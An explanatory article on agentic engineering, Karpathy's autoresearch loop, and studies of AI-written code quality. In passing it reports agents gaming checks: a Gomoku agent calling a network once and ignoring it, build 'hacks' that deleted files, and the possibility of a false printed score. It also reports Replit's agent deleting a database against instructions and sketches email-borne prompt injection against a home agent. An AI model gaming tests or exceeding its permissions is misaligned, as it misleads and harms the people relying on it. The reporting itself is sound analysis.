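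Osmani added that the criteria have to be correct. Some goals are also hard to express as tests. A commenter in bigwheels' discussion asked how game developers could write criteria in advance, which seemed "borderline impossible" because whether a game feels good is so visual and personal.

OpenAI built a version of the method into Codex in April 2026. As Willison described it, a user can set a goal and Codex will keep working until it judges that it has reached the goal or has used up its budget. This is convenient for goals without a test, but it means the agent evaluates its own work.

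### Testing a fast function against a slow one

One technique in the notes was to have the agent write a slow but obviously correct algorithm first, then speed it up without changing its results.

Suppose a shop records how much its takings rose or fell each day and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the largest total gain. If the changes are 3, −5, 4, 2 and −1, the best run is the 4 and the 2, for a gain of 6. The simplest program adds up every possible run and keeps the highest total:

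```
def best_run(changes):
    best = changes[0]
    for start in range(len(changes)):
        for end in range(start + 1, len(changes) + 1):
            best = max(best, sum(changes[start:end]))
    return best
```

A programmer can compare these six lines with the description in a minute. But the function is slow, because it adds up each run of days from scratch, and 1,000 days contain 500,500 runs.

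The programmer now asks for a faster version. It has to give the same answer as the slow one on 100 random lists of ten days, and it has to handle 1,000 days in under a hundredth of a second. The agent may not edit the slow function or the tests. Suppose it writes this:

```
def best_run_fast(changes):
    best = total = 0
    for change in changes:
        total = max(0, total + change)
        best = max(best, total)
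    return best
```

This version goes through the list once, keeping a running total and resetting it to zero whenever it would fall below zero. For the five days above, the total goes 3, 0, 4, 6, 5, and the highest value is 6, the correct answer.

The fast function has a bug, though. If takings fell by 4, 1 and 3 on successive days, it returns 0, although no run of days had that total. The slow function returns −1, for the least bad day.

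The random lists will probably miss this bug. If each day is equally likely to bring a rise or a fall, only one in 1,024 ten-day lists contains nothing but falls. The chance of getting at least one such list is about 9% with 100 lists and only 62% with 1,000. Adding ten single-day lists to the original 100 would catch the bug 99.9% of the time, because half of all single-day lists are a fall.

Other faults need a different check altogether:

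| Fault in the fast version | Does comparing it with the slow version catch the fault? |
|---|---|
| It ignores the last day | Almost certainly, because the last day is often part of the best run |
| It returns 0 when every day is a fall | Only if a test list contains nothing but falls |
| It is no faster than the original | No, but the time limit does |
| It uses 100 lines where six would do | No, someone has to read it |
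| It has stored the answers to the test lists | Only if the lists are new each time |
| The shop wanted percentage gains | No, because both versions make the same mistake |

The last fault, an unstated wrong assumption, is the kind Karpathy said was most common. If the agent also writes the slow function, as he suggested, the person should read at least that part, because everything else depends on it. The technique still saves a lot of reading when the fast version is long and complicated.

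The rule against editing the tests and the use of new lists guard against cheating. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) described agents as "weird digital interns who will absolutely cheat if you give them a chance". Tests may also reduce bloat a little, though they can't detect it. In *Writing about Agentic Engineering Patterns*, Willison says that agents write more succinct and reliable code when the tests are written first.

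Programmers have used the same approach on large projects. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, had an agent look for ways to speed up Liquid, a 20-year-old program that turns templates into web pages. He gave it 974 existing tests and a script that measured speed. Willison reported that Liquid ran 53% faster on the benchmark after about 120 experiments.

Jarred Sumner went further with Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. He used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which added more than a million lines. The existing tests could run against either version and made about a million checks. Sumner also had agents review the code for faults, and looked for problems in their output himself. Claude Code has used the new version since June. According to Sumner, startup became 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". He works for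 Anthropic, so he was reporting on his employer's model.

Liquid and Bun were unusually well suited to this because the new code was supposed to behave exactly like the old code and the tests already existed. For a new feature, the old tests show only that nothing else has broken. Another commenter in bigwheels' discussion said his colleagues gave a customer's requirements to an agent and shipped the result once it passed the existing tests, without understanding much of it, and that they had tested their work more when they wrote it themselves.

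### The post of 4 February

Karpathy introduced the name in a post for the first anniversary of vibe coding, which gu-log reprinted in full. He wrote that programming with agents was becoming a default way of working for professionals, "except with more oversight and scrutiny". He said many people had tried to find a name to distinguish this from vibe coding, and his current favourite was "agentic engineering".

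Karpathy calls the work "agentic" because "you are not writing the code directly 99% of the time" but directing and overseeing agents. He calls it "engineering" because there is "an art & science and expertise to it", which people can learn and get better at.

The 99% is hard to take literally. In his notes nine days earlier, he wrote that edits and touch-ups had made up a fifth of his own work in December. He may have stopped making most of those by February, or he may have rounded up for effect. He was also describing a "new default" for professionals in general, without giving a source.

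The best evidence then available was unclear. Osmani cited Armin Ronacher's poll of 5,000 developers, in which 44% wrote less than a tenth of their code by hand and another 26% wrote between a tenth and a half. Later in the same article, he wrote that 44% still wrote over 90% by hand. The three groups add up to 114%, so at least one figure is wrong. Even if the first figure is right, 56% of the developers still wrote at least a tenth of their code by hand.

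Karpathy's "more oversight and scrutiny" means more than in vibe coding, a standard almost any checking would meet. He didn't say whether programmers should read each diff, write tests or set limits in advance, so two programmers could both follow the post and check their agents' work very differently.

Karpathy wrote that the goal was to gain the leverage of agents "without any compromise on the quality of the software". He offered no measurements or examples to show that anyone had reached it. His January notes suggest that reaching it took work, since the agents' first drafts were bloated and the person using them had to notice the bloat.

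Keeping quality constant might not be enough, either. The software consultant James Shore, whom Willison quoted in May, argued that a team that writes code twice as fast has to halve the maintenance each line needs. If every 1,000 lines take an hour of maintenance a month, a team that adds 10,000 lines in a year will end the year with ten more hours of maintenance a month. If agents help it add 20,000 lines of equally good code, it will have 20 more. If the agents also write more lines than the job needs, the extra lines add maintenance without adding features.

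### Delegation and expertise

Three weeks later, in a post of 25 February quoted by gu-log, Karpathy saw the greatest leverage in setting up a long-running agent to manage several coding agents at once. In January he had considered talk of agent swarms premature and was running only a few sessions himself. He may have changed his mind within a month, or he may not have counted a handful of agents under one manager as a swarm.

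In a reply to that post, he said the goal was to "put agents into longer loops and remove yourself as the bottleneck". He added a saying from Tesla, "Every action is error". gu-log took this as a rule for factories, where a worker can introduce a fault every time they touch something. But Karpathy had worked on Autopilot, so he may have been thinking of drivers, who have to act when the system gets something wrong. In software, the equivalent would be a programmer having to correct an agent.

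This is quite different from the advice to watch agents like a hawk, since someone watching an agent is almost by definition the bottleneck. The two pieces of advice fit together if better tests and instructions gradually replace the watching, which is how Karpathy's success criteria are supposed to work. But the tests in the shop example couldn't detect bloated code. A programmer who stops watching the agent needs another way to catch it, and Karpathy didn't suggest one in these replies.

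When someone said programmers were now just "prompters", Karpathy replied that deep technical expertise "may be even more of a multiplier than before", at least at the top. He had said much the same to the person who asked about beginners. His own examples support this. The home-camera dashboard depended on his expertise, and he could get 1,000 lines of code cut to 100 because he knew a simpler method existed.

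Other programmers agreed, but most of them were experts too. Fowler (2026) reported in *Fragments* that senior developers at a retreat discussed their future and decided it was bright, "as befits a gathering of many senior developers". They expected to spend more time on system structure and less on syntax. Osmani also thought senior engineers would benefit most, because they know what good code looks like and can correct an agent efficiently.

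Graham Dumpleton, who has spent many years on tools that intercept and record what a Python program does, provided a more detailed case in August 2026. He had an agent write every line of a new one, called wrapture. In a passage that Willison quoted, Dumpleton insisted that this wasn't vibe coding, because he knew the field and "exactly what the result needed to be". His knowledge gave him something to compare the agent's work with, as the slow function did in the shop example. A beginner would have had to trust the agent or find another standard.

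One reader of Osmani's newsletter doubted that Karpathy was the right kind of expert, arguing that AI researchers are often passable software engineers at best. That seems unfair to someone who writes code for other people to study. But he had mostly worked on his own small projects, and expertise in those isn't the same as knowing how to keep a large company's software running.

### The April talk

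Karpathy compared vibe coding with agentic engineering again at a conference in San Francisco held by the investment firm Sequoia. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the firm, interviewed him in front of founders and researchers. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates the conference to 20 April 2026.

In the recording transcribed in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy said that vibe coding was about "raising the floor" so that anyone could make software, while agentic engineering was about "preserving the quality bar of what existed before in professional software". He mentioned security in particular, which he had left out of the original vibe coding post. He said professionals were "not allowed to introduce vulnerabilities" and remained responsible for their software "just as before".

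This is clearer than the February post because it establishes who is responsible for faults. If an agent writes code that leaks customers' data, the engineer can't blame the agent. It doesn't specify how much of the code the engineer has to read. Karpathy said people should be in charge of aesthetics, judgement and taste, along with "a little bit of oversight".

He wanted the person and the agent to write a detailed specification together, and the agent to then fill in the rest. For example, he had forgotten many of the commands for rearranging tensors, the grids of numbers used in neural networks, because he could leave them to agents. But he still needed to know whether a command copied the numbers or rearranged them in place. An unnecessary copy of a tensor with a billion four-byte numbers takes up another four gigabytes of memory, even though the program gives the same answer and passes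 the same tests.

Karpathy's main example of a bad decision by an agent was the MenuGen payment fault, and he said that agents "still make mistakes" of this kind. The fault shows why a person should insist on unique user IDs in the specification. But it is poor evidence about the agents of April 2026, because he had described it in his MenuGen post a year earlier, when he was using Claude 3.7.

More recently, Karpathy tried to reduce the training of an LLM to the simplest possible program, which he called microGPT. He kept asking a model to "simplify more", but it couldn't, and he said that trying to get it to felt like pulling teeth. Agents had easily cut 1,000 lines to 100 in January, but only after he suggested a simpler method, whereas with microGPT he was asking the model to find one itself. He suspected that companies don't reward models for elegant code in training, and saw no fundamental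 reason why they couldn't start. The missing reward would also explain the "gross" code he complained about in the talk, which worked but gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" when he looked at it.

He also proposed a way to test job candidates. Candidates would use agents to build a secure copy of Twitter, and then ten Codex agents would try to break into it. A candidate would fail if the attackers got in, though the site may still have a hole that they missed.

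Karpathy thought that people who were very good at agentic engineering gained "a lot more than 10x", which would be hard to combine with careful checking. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of six hours of writing code and four of deciding what to build and checking the result. If an agent writes all the code instantly, the job still takes four hours, so the programmer is 2.5 times as fast. To become ten times as fast, the programmer also has to cut the deciding and checking to one hour. Good tests might make that safe, but the programmer could also get there by checking less. Karpathy gave no measurements to support his figure, which is far above any speedup METR has found in its trials.

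In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says he gave an LLM the transcript of the talk and his recent posts and had it write a summary and a cleaned-up transcript. He read the result and thought it was "ok without glaring mistakes". People quoting the talk should therefore be careful which version they use.

According to the summary, an agentic engineer will "inspect diffs", write tests, manage permissions and "isolate worktrees", which means giving each agent its own copy of the project's files. Karpathy didn't say in the recording that an agentic engineer inspects diffs or isolates worktrees. The LLM may have taken these practices from his posts or added them because they are common advice. He approved the text, so he presumably agrees with them, but the summary doesn't show that he followed them himself.

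In the recording, Karpathy said he came to trust the agents more and more in December, and finished, "and then I was vibe coding". The audience laughed. The LLM that cleaned up the transcript also cut that remark, and a little further on it changed "vibe coding all the time" to "coding all the time". Karpathy was talking about side projects, which he had vibe coded before, but someone who read only the edited version would think he had been more careful than he said he was. He checked the text and either missed the change or didn't mind it.

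### Whether the name marks a new practice

Programmers were already working this way before Karpathy named it. On 7 October 2025, Willison proposed the term "vibe engineering" for the way experienced professionals use LLMs to work faster while remaining accountable for the result. By then he was running several agents at once, two months before Karpathy's December shift. In February 2026 he added a note that "agentic engineering" seemed to be becoming the preferred term.

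Osmani had preferred "AI-assisted engineering" and thought "vibe" sounded too casual, particularly to a manager responsible for a payment system. He welcomed Karpathy's term "agentic engineering" on the day it appeared, because an engineer could put it in a job description without embarrassment. That is a good reason to adopt the term, but it has little to do with whether the practice is new.

Much of the method is also old. Willison's list of vibe engineering practices included automated tests, planning, documentation, code review and careful manual testing, and he pointed out that senior engineers already did almost all of them. Osmani's method was to plan the work, give the agent a well-defined task, review the code, test it and take responsibility for it. Karpathy's own routine from April 2025 had most of the same steps.

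The larger change is that agents do more between one human check and the next. In April 2025 Karpathy asked for one small change, then read and tested it before asking for another. An agent given success criteria might make and reject dozens of changes before he sees any. Testing therefore matters more, and the person's job starts to look more like management. This is a real difference from earlier AI-assisted programming, but it came with better agents and would have happened whatever the practice was called.

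People who use the name also disagree about how much of the code a person should read. Osmani wanted engineers to review an agent's code as strictly as a colleague's, and wrote that a module "doesn't go in" if they can't explain what it does. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines the term as developing software with the assistance of coding agents, though he expects people to keep verifying the results until they are confident in them. By May he was no longer reading every line of his own production code, and in August he argued that reading every line had "never been the most effective way" to check a change. Cherny said in September that code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people, and listed many automated checks that Anthropic uses to enforce it.

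*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) is named for the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. Even careful teams can develop this gap. Osmani thought it was a particular problem in agentic engineering, which he had recommended five weeks earlier.

The software company StrongDM has gone furthest. It adopted a rule in 2025 that nobody reads the code, Willison said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*. StrongDM's practice fits the wording of Willison's definition of agentic engineering, but it meets Osmani's rule about modules only if its engineers can explain code they have never read.

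## Autoresearch and the March 2026 interview

In early March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which an agent works alone overnight, trying to improve the training of an LLM. The project follows his January advice to give agents success criteria instead of step-by-step instructions. In a podcast interview on 20 March, he explained why he wanted to work this way.

### How the loop works

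Autoresearch uses a cut-down version of nanochat, the teaching project he had written mostly by hand, which runs on a single chip. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, listed three files that matter:

- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The person writes and revises this file.
- `train.py` contains the model and the code that trains it. The agent may change anything in this file and nothing outside it.
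- `prepare.py` contains the parts that stay fixed, including the data preparation and the function that scores the model.

The person starts Claude Code, Codex or a similar agent and asks it to read `program.md`. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. Change `train.py`.
2. Train a new model for five minutes.
3. Score the model on text it hasn't trained on.
4. Keep the change if the score is better than the best so far. Otherwise, go back to the previous version.
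5. Think of another change and start again.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the text, and a byte is roughly one character in English. Better predictions lower the score. For example, a model needs one bit to encode a character if it gave that character a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a probability of one quarter.

The five-minute time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model might learn more from each sentence but get through fewer sentences in that time, and the score shows whether it does better overall. But the best settings depend on the chip, so people with different hardware can't compare results.

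Five-minute runs allow 12 experiments an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night, which Karpathy rounded to 100. The five-minute limit doesn't include startup time. If startup and the agent's own work add a minute to each run, only 80 runs will fit in a night.

VentureBeat reported that in one overnight session the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. That is like raising the typical probability of the right character from 50.1% to 51.1%. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes what must be the same session, since it lasted 10.5 hours and improved the score by 2.8%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), which allows more adjustments in five minutes.

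The rule for keeping changes is greedy, meaning that it never accepts a change that makes the score worse. Suppose a larger model would help, but only with a smaller step size. Either change alone would worsen the score and be discarded, so the agent has to think of trying both at once.

### What 700 experiments found

Karpathy also had an agent work on nanochat itself for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that improved the score, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). He then applied those changes to a 24-layer model, which cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That saves 13 minutes, or about $5 at the $24 an hour he had quoted for renting eight chips.

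The numbers are approximate. At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take 58 hours, so the agent must have worked for more than two days, kept some experiments under five minutes, or run some in parallel.

Several of the 20 changes corrected Karpathy's oversights. He had left out a multiplier, so the model spread its attention too thinly over earlier words. He had also forgotten to regularize one group of the model's numbers (that is, to apply the usual pressure to keep them small). Other changes adjusted the optimizer and the model's starting values. He said on the podcast that he had two decades of experience with this kind of work and had thought the project was fairly well tuned. The settings affect each other, so changing one can mean retuning the rest, which is tedious to do by hand.

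Karpathy said that none of this was groundbreaking research. Critics compared it to AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his reply that one older method was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

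A commenter on Hacker News accepted that in theory but thought standard search methods would have found most of the actual changes much faster. Karpathy partly conceded the point in the same discussion, writing that without more specific instructions the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning", which means adjusting settings that a programmer normally chooses before training. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, another project that tries to train a small model quickly. This time the agent also added new parts to the model, some of which helped, and the training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

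In October Karpathy had found agents "net unhelpful" on the same code base, where they had to write code that fitted his unusual design and that students could follow. The models had improved by March, but the task was also different. An agent only had to lower a number, and the computer could reject its failures without taking up any of his time.

METR (2026) listed the nanochat speedup among anecdotal evidence that agents can accelerate AI research. The speedup is better evidence than most of Karpathy's statements about his own work, because he published the code and anyone with the hardware can time it.

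### Whether luck inflates the gain

Two training runs of the same program can get slightly different scores because the model's starting values are random. Anyone who tries hundreds of changes and keeps the ones that score better will therefore keep some that were only lucky.

If none of the agent's changes made any difference, the first would still have a one in two chance of beating the original score. The second would have a one in three chance of being the best of three scores, the third a one in four chance of being the best of four, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the number of useless changes the agent would keep on average. The first row below uses a chart from Karpathy's launch post, which Garry's List reproduced.

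| Experiments | Changes kept if none had any effect | Changes actually kept |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | About 4 | 15 |
| About 700 | About 6 | About 20 |

Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the results, though a few of the 20 changes may do nothing.

Luck also makes the final score look better than it should. If scores typically vary by 0.001 from run to run, the best of 126 useless experiments would look about 0.0026 better than the original, a small fraction of the overnight gain of 0.0282. If scores vary by 0.005, luck could account for nearly half of the gain. One reader on Hacker News asked how much the results depended on the random starting values, which affects how much of the overnight gain could be luck.

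It matters much less for the 11% gain, because the agent chose its changes on the small model and Karpathy measured the gain on a larger one that trained for far longer. A change that had only helped by chance in a short run would save no time there. The larger run also helps to answer another reader's worry, that the agent might pick changes that help in the first five minutes and hurt later.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. nanochat's leaderboard records how long a model takes to reach GPT-2's result on a set of tests called CORE. According to the rules hosted by Mintlify, CORE "can be noisy", so a lucky result could let a slightly shorter run qualify. The changes may also suit this model, text and hardware better than others. A Hacker News commenter called that possibility "industrialized overfitting", and another replied that machine-learning researchers basically did this already.

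### Shopify's Liquid

Tobias Lütke applied a variant of autoresearch to ordinary software when he had an agent speed up Liquid, Shopify's template program. The agent could keep a change if Liquid's 974 tests passed and the benchmark ran faster. After about 120 experiments, Lütke opened a pull request with 93 commits.

The headline figure, "53% faster", referred to a drop from 7,469 microseconds to 3,534 (Ubirata Online, 2026), so the new code took a little under half as long. One of the changes Willison described was to store the text form of every whole number from 0 to 999, so that Liquid didn't have to create it again each time a page was built.

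When Lütke announced the result, he warned, "This is probably somewhat overfit", and Shopify's engineering blog reprinted the caveat. The agent had tuned Liquid for one set of sample templates, and real shops use others. Unlike Karpathy, who checked his gains on a larger model, Lütke reported the speed on the benchmark the agent had been using.

Lütke's pull request seems to have stalled. Ubirata Online, which isn't a strong source, said in May that nobody had merged it. The list of Liquid releases on ecosyste.ms is better evidence for this. In June, the latest release listed was still one from March, which included a higher-numbered pull request but not Lütke's.

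Two programmers proposed alternatives in early April. cpakman (2026), in *Performance*, offered a much smaller set of changes that made Liquid 11% faster. The main version still took 7,983 microseconds in that comparison, about as long as before Lütke's work. jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, timed only the step that cuts a template into pieces:

| Version of Liquid | Time for that step |
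|---|---|
| March release | 376 microseconds |
| Lütke's pull request | 219 microseconds |
| jg-rp's alternative | 196 microseconds |

These timings, taken on another person's computer, confirm that part of the speedup was real. They also suggest that the agent hadn't found the fastest approach, even after 120 experiments.

Quality may be one reason Shopify hadn't released the code. Ubirata Online quoted the developer Josh Moody, who called it "just bad". On Hacker News, a programmer with a lot of optimization experience said he avoided measuring some speedups because he couldn't see how to turn them into robust production code. cpakman's smaller version shows how easily this kind of code goes wrong. Reviews found three errors in how it read names and numbers, along with a security gap, and cpakman fixed them all. That version returns to the old, slower method whenever the new one can't handle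 a template.

In another Shopify project, a person had to separate an agent's good ideas from its bad ones. David Cortés, who built the tool that Lütke used, had an agent shorten the build time for a library of page components from an initial 19.1 seconds. The agent found that one step was processing all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. It also tried unacceptable "ugly hacks", such as removing a lot of files. Because the hacks also reduced the measured build time, Cortés had to identify them himself. After he discarded them, the build was still 65% faster than at the start.

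### The interview of 20 March

Sarah Guo interviewed Karpathy on the No Priors podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026). He repeated that the split between manual coding and agents had reversed in December, and said the agents' share had since grown a lot. He added, "I don't think I've typed, like, a line of code probably since December".

His remark is hard to reconcile with his January notes, which put edits and touch-ups at a fifth of his December work and described him making edits by hand in a code editor. If those edits count as typing code, he was still typing some in late January. He may have meant that he no longer wrote new code, or he may have forgotten the small corrections. He also qualified the remark with "I don't think" and "probably", which makes it less definite than the headline of Ma (2026), *OpenAI cofounder says he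 hasn’t written a line of code in months*. The evidence suggests that he typed very little code by March, but not that he stopped completely on a particular date.

Karpathy was also trying to run several agents at once. He was following the example of Peter Steinberger, the creator of the personal agent OpenClaw, who had posted a photo of a monitor covered in Codex sessions. Karpathy said that each session took about 20 minutes and that Steinberger had about ten copies of his projects open and moved between them assigning work. One agent might write a feature while a second wrote a feature that wouldn't interfere with the first and a third did research.

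In that setup, Karpathy said, you try to review the agents' work as best you can, "depending on how much you care about that code". This is close to how he had worked since 2025, reading code he planned to rely on and skipping code that didn't matter. But parallel agents make careful review much harder. If ten agents each take 20 minutes per task, one finishes every two minutes on average. A reviewer who reads ten lines a minute, as assumed earlier, has time for 20 lines of each result. If the agents write more than that, the reviewer has to slow them down, let the work pile up or leave some of it unread.

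Karpathy said he got nervous when he had unused capacity left on his subscriptions, just as he had as a student when his chips sat idle. When agents failed, he tended to see it as a "skill issue", meaning he hadn't given them good enough instructions or tools. That attitude encourages experimentation, but it can make a programmer too slow to conclude that an agent can't do the job.

### Removing the person from the loop

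In February Karpathy had defined agentic engineering as professional work in which a person directs and oversees agents. He told No Priors that to get the most out of the tools, you have to "remove yourself as the bottleneck", so that you don't have to be there to type the next request. He said he had already posted this idea online. His example was autoresearch, where he could set an objective, a metric and limits once, then leave the agent to work.

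Under this approach, most of the oversight happens before the agent starts. In autoresearch, the person decides what counts as better, how long each experiment may take and which file the agent may change, but doesn't approve individual steps. In his instructions, Karpathy tells users to "disable all permissions", presumably meaning the prompts that ask for approval. In August 2025 he had advised against running agents that way.

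The score identifies the failed changes, so a person can review every successful one without reading the rest. At ten minutes a change, reading all 700 would take 117 hours, while reading the 20 successful ones would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Karpathy said he limited the agent to one file partly to keep its diffs "reviewable". Nanochat's leaderboard also requires clean, readable code that isn't too "hacky", which the score can't measure.

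He also thought researchers judged their own experiments poorly because they were too confident in their ideas. In his plan for AI companies, people and an automated scientist would add ideas to a queue, and agents would test them on small models. People might sometimes review and merge the successful changes. Kahn quoted him as writing that humans would "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

Guo suggested having a model improve `program.md`, using data on which instructions had led to the most progress. Karpathy liked the idea. The agent would then follow instructions written by a model, and the person would mainly choose the metric.

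Karpathy had explained in November 2025 why some jobs suit this approach. In a passage that Willison quoted, he wrote that an AI system can practise a task if it meets three conditions, and autoresearch meets all of them:

| Condition | In autoresearch |
|---|---|
| The system can start a new attempt | The agent can restore the last good version |
| It can make many attempts | Each one takes five minutes |
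| Something can score each attempt automatically | The scoring function does |

Karpathy was describing how companies train models, but the same conditions apply to an agent searching for better code. He told Guo that rewriting slow code to do exactly the same thing faster was a perfect fit.

### Goals that a score can't capture

One of the two main caveats Karpathy gave in the interview was that an agent can't improve something this way if nobody can evaluate it. For many goals, a score captures only part of what the person wants.

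Ubirata Online described an example from the autoresearch discussion pages. A researcher wanted an agent to train a neural network to play Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The agent instead wrote a conventional search program, which won 99.3% of its games without using a network. When the researcher added a check that the program called the network, the agent passed it by calling the network once, ignoring the answer and continuing with its own search.

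Autoresearch reduces this risk by putting the scoring function in a file the agent isn't supposed to touch. But as charleslow explained, `train.py` contains the lines that stop the run and call the scoring function. An agent could in principle ignore the time limit or print a false score without editing any other file. Someone reading the 20 successful changes would probably notice.

His second caveat was that agents' abilities were very uneven. He said working with one felt like talking to a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at the same time. Agents sometimes returned completely wrong results, and he still got frustrated with them all the time. He said that if people tried to go too far beyond what the models could do, the whole system became "net not useful". He had used almost the same words about nanochat in October.

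As in his December review, he traced this to training on problems that a computer can check. Companies find it harder to reward a model for understanding what someone meant or asking questions at the right time. He gave the example that a model that could work on a program for hours would still tell the same joke as years ago, about scientists not trusting atoms because they make everything up.

In an April post that Willison quoted, Karpathy added a commercial reason for the models' uneven abilities. He wrote that OpenAI's best coding model could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base, while the company's free voice mode failed at the "dumbest questions". Companies put more work into coding, he argued, because code was easier to test and more valuable to business customers.

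This unevenness is a problem for anyone who wants to let agents work unsupervised. A programmer who has watched an agent speed up hundreds of functions may trust it with a vaguer job, where it is much weaker and no test will catch its mistakes.

### Dobby and the access he withheld

Karpathy was more cautious with an agent that ran his house. He had built it in January and called it a "claw", after OpenClaw. Claws keep running when their owner isn't using them, remember more than an ordinary coding agent and receive instructions through a messaging app. He named his claw Dobby, after the house-elf in Harry Potter.

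He first asked the agent to find a Sonos sound system that he thought he had. The agent searched his home network, found the system, discovered that it had no password and worked out how to control it. After about three requests, music was playing in his study. Dobby went on to control the lights, heating, window shades, pool, spa and security system, replacing six separate apps. When a delivery truck arrived, it sent him a picture and a message.

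But he hadn't given Dobby access to his email or calendar. He said he was still a little suspicious of the technology, which was new and rough, and was worried about security and privacy. He had also been too distracted to do more with it, he said. In February he had written that he was "a bit sus'd" to run OpenClaw. He liked the look of NanoClaw better, an alternative with a core of about 4,000 lines that he felt he could understand and check. It also ran everything in containers, which wall a program off from the rest of the computer.

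It makes sense to be careful with email because a stranger could send instructions that the agent mistakes for its owner's. The agent could then forward private emails or reset passwords before its owner noticed, and restoring an earlier version of the code wouldn't undo the damage. By contrast, if Dobby turns off the wrong light, Karpathy can see the mistake and turn the light back on.

The security system is harder to explain on those grounds, because a mistake there could also be serious. Karpathy didn't say whether Dobby could disarm the alarm or only watch the camera.

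## What studies found about the quality and review of AI-written code

Two of Karpathy's claims apply to software in general, so they can be tested against other people's evidence. His February 2025 post implied that unread code is tolerable only in throwaway projects. A year later he wrote that professionals could use agents "without any compromise on the quality of the software", as long as they oversaw the work.

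Most of the research covers agents from before December 2025, when Karpathy says they began to work. Much of it also uses the same dataset, AIDev, which contains more than 900,000 GitHub pull requests. Papers that agree may therefore be based on the same pull requests.

### Unread code with real users

Lovable, a Swedish service, builds web apps from plain-language descriptions. In May 2025, 170 of 1,645 apps made with it had a fault that let anyone access users' personal information. As with the sidebar that showed account details, the makers could easily have missed the fault by testing with a single account. A reviewer could have asked what stops one customer from requesting another's records. An automated test could check this by logging in as one user and requesting another's data, but someone has to think to write that test.

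The Lovable figure has no comparison group. It doesn't show how often beginners who write apps by hand make the same mistake, or how many of the makers had looked at their code.

In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, reported that Replit's AI agent had deleted a database although he had told it to change nothing. A model can fail to follow such an instruction, and reading a diff afterwards couldn't have saved the data. A reviewer could have refused the deletion if the agent had needed approval for it. An engineer could also have given the agent a copy of the database, or an account without permission to delete anything.

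Both cases support Karpathy's caution about unread code, although even an abandoned weekend app can hold strangers' personal data.

Two companies that sell code checking, and so benefit when customers worry about AI-written code, have published broader figures. Veracode, a security-testing company, reported in October 2025 that LLMs had become far better over three years at writing code that works, but generally no better at writing secure code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reported in December 2025 that among 470 open-source pull requests, those with AI co-authors had about 1.7 times as many issues as human ones, and 2.74 times as many security vulnerabilities.

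*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), an academic comparison of five agents, counted "security smells", patterns in code that often indicate a weakness. It found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests, a lower share than among human pull requests. The rate was 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex, but 9.5% for Claude Code, roughly twice the human rate. A smell may not be exploitable, so these results don't refute the vendors' claims, but the differences between agents make a single figure for "AI code" hard to believe.

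### Code that passed its tests

METR (2026) measured how much the kind of success criteria that Karpathy recommends can miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with automated tests to check whether an agent has fixed each issue. METR asked four active maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review any pull request. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

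The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%.

Even on this more generous scale, the models' scores from maintainers were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't properly fix the issue.

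The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of its additional passing patches for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. These quality problems fit Karpathy's complaint about bloated code.

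METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thought better prompting could solve many of the problems. The experiment shows why someone has to supervise an agent even when its tests pass, but not how good the code would be after that. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

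*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during review, such as compatibility with existing code, into separate tests. Many repairs that resolved the reported issue still failed these tests. An agent could work towards such requirements by itself, but a person would have to state them first.

### Complexity and later fixes

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, followed 518 open-source repositories that had begun to receive pull requests from agents, including Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Devin. They compared them with similar repositories over a period ending in November 2025. To measure quality, they used a program that counts suspicious patterns in code and scores how hard the code's logic is to follow. The second measure, cognitive complexity, tends to rise when a programmer nests one condition inside another.

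| Average change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | The project already used an AI code editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings about suspicious patterns | +18% | +19% |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the last column, only the rise in complexity is statistically significant, so these projects ended up with more complex code and no lasting gain in speed.

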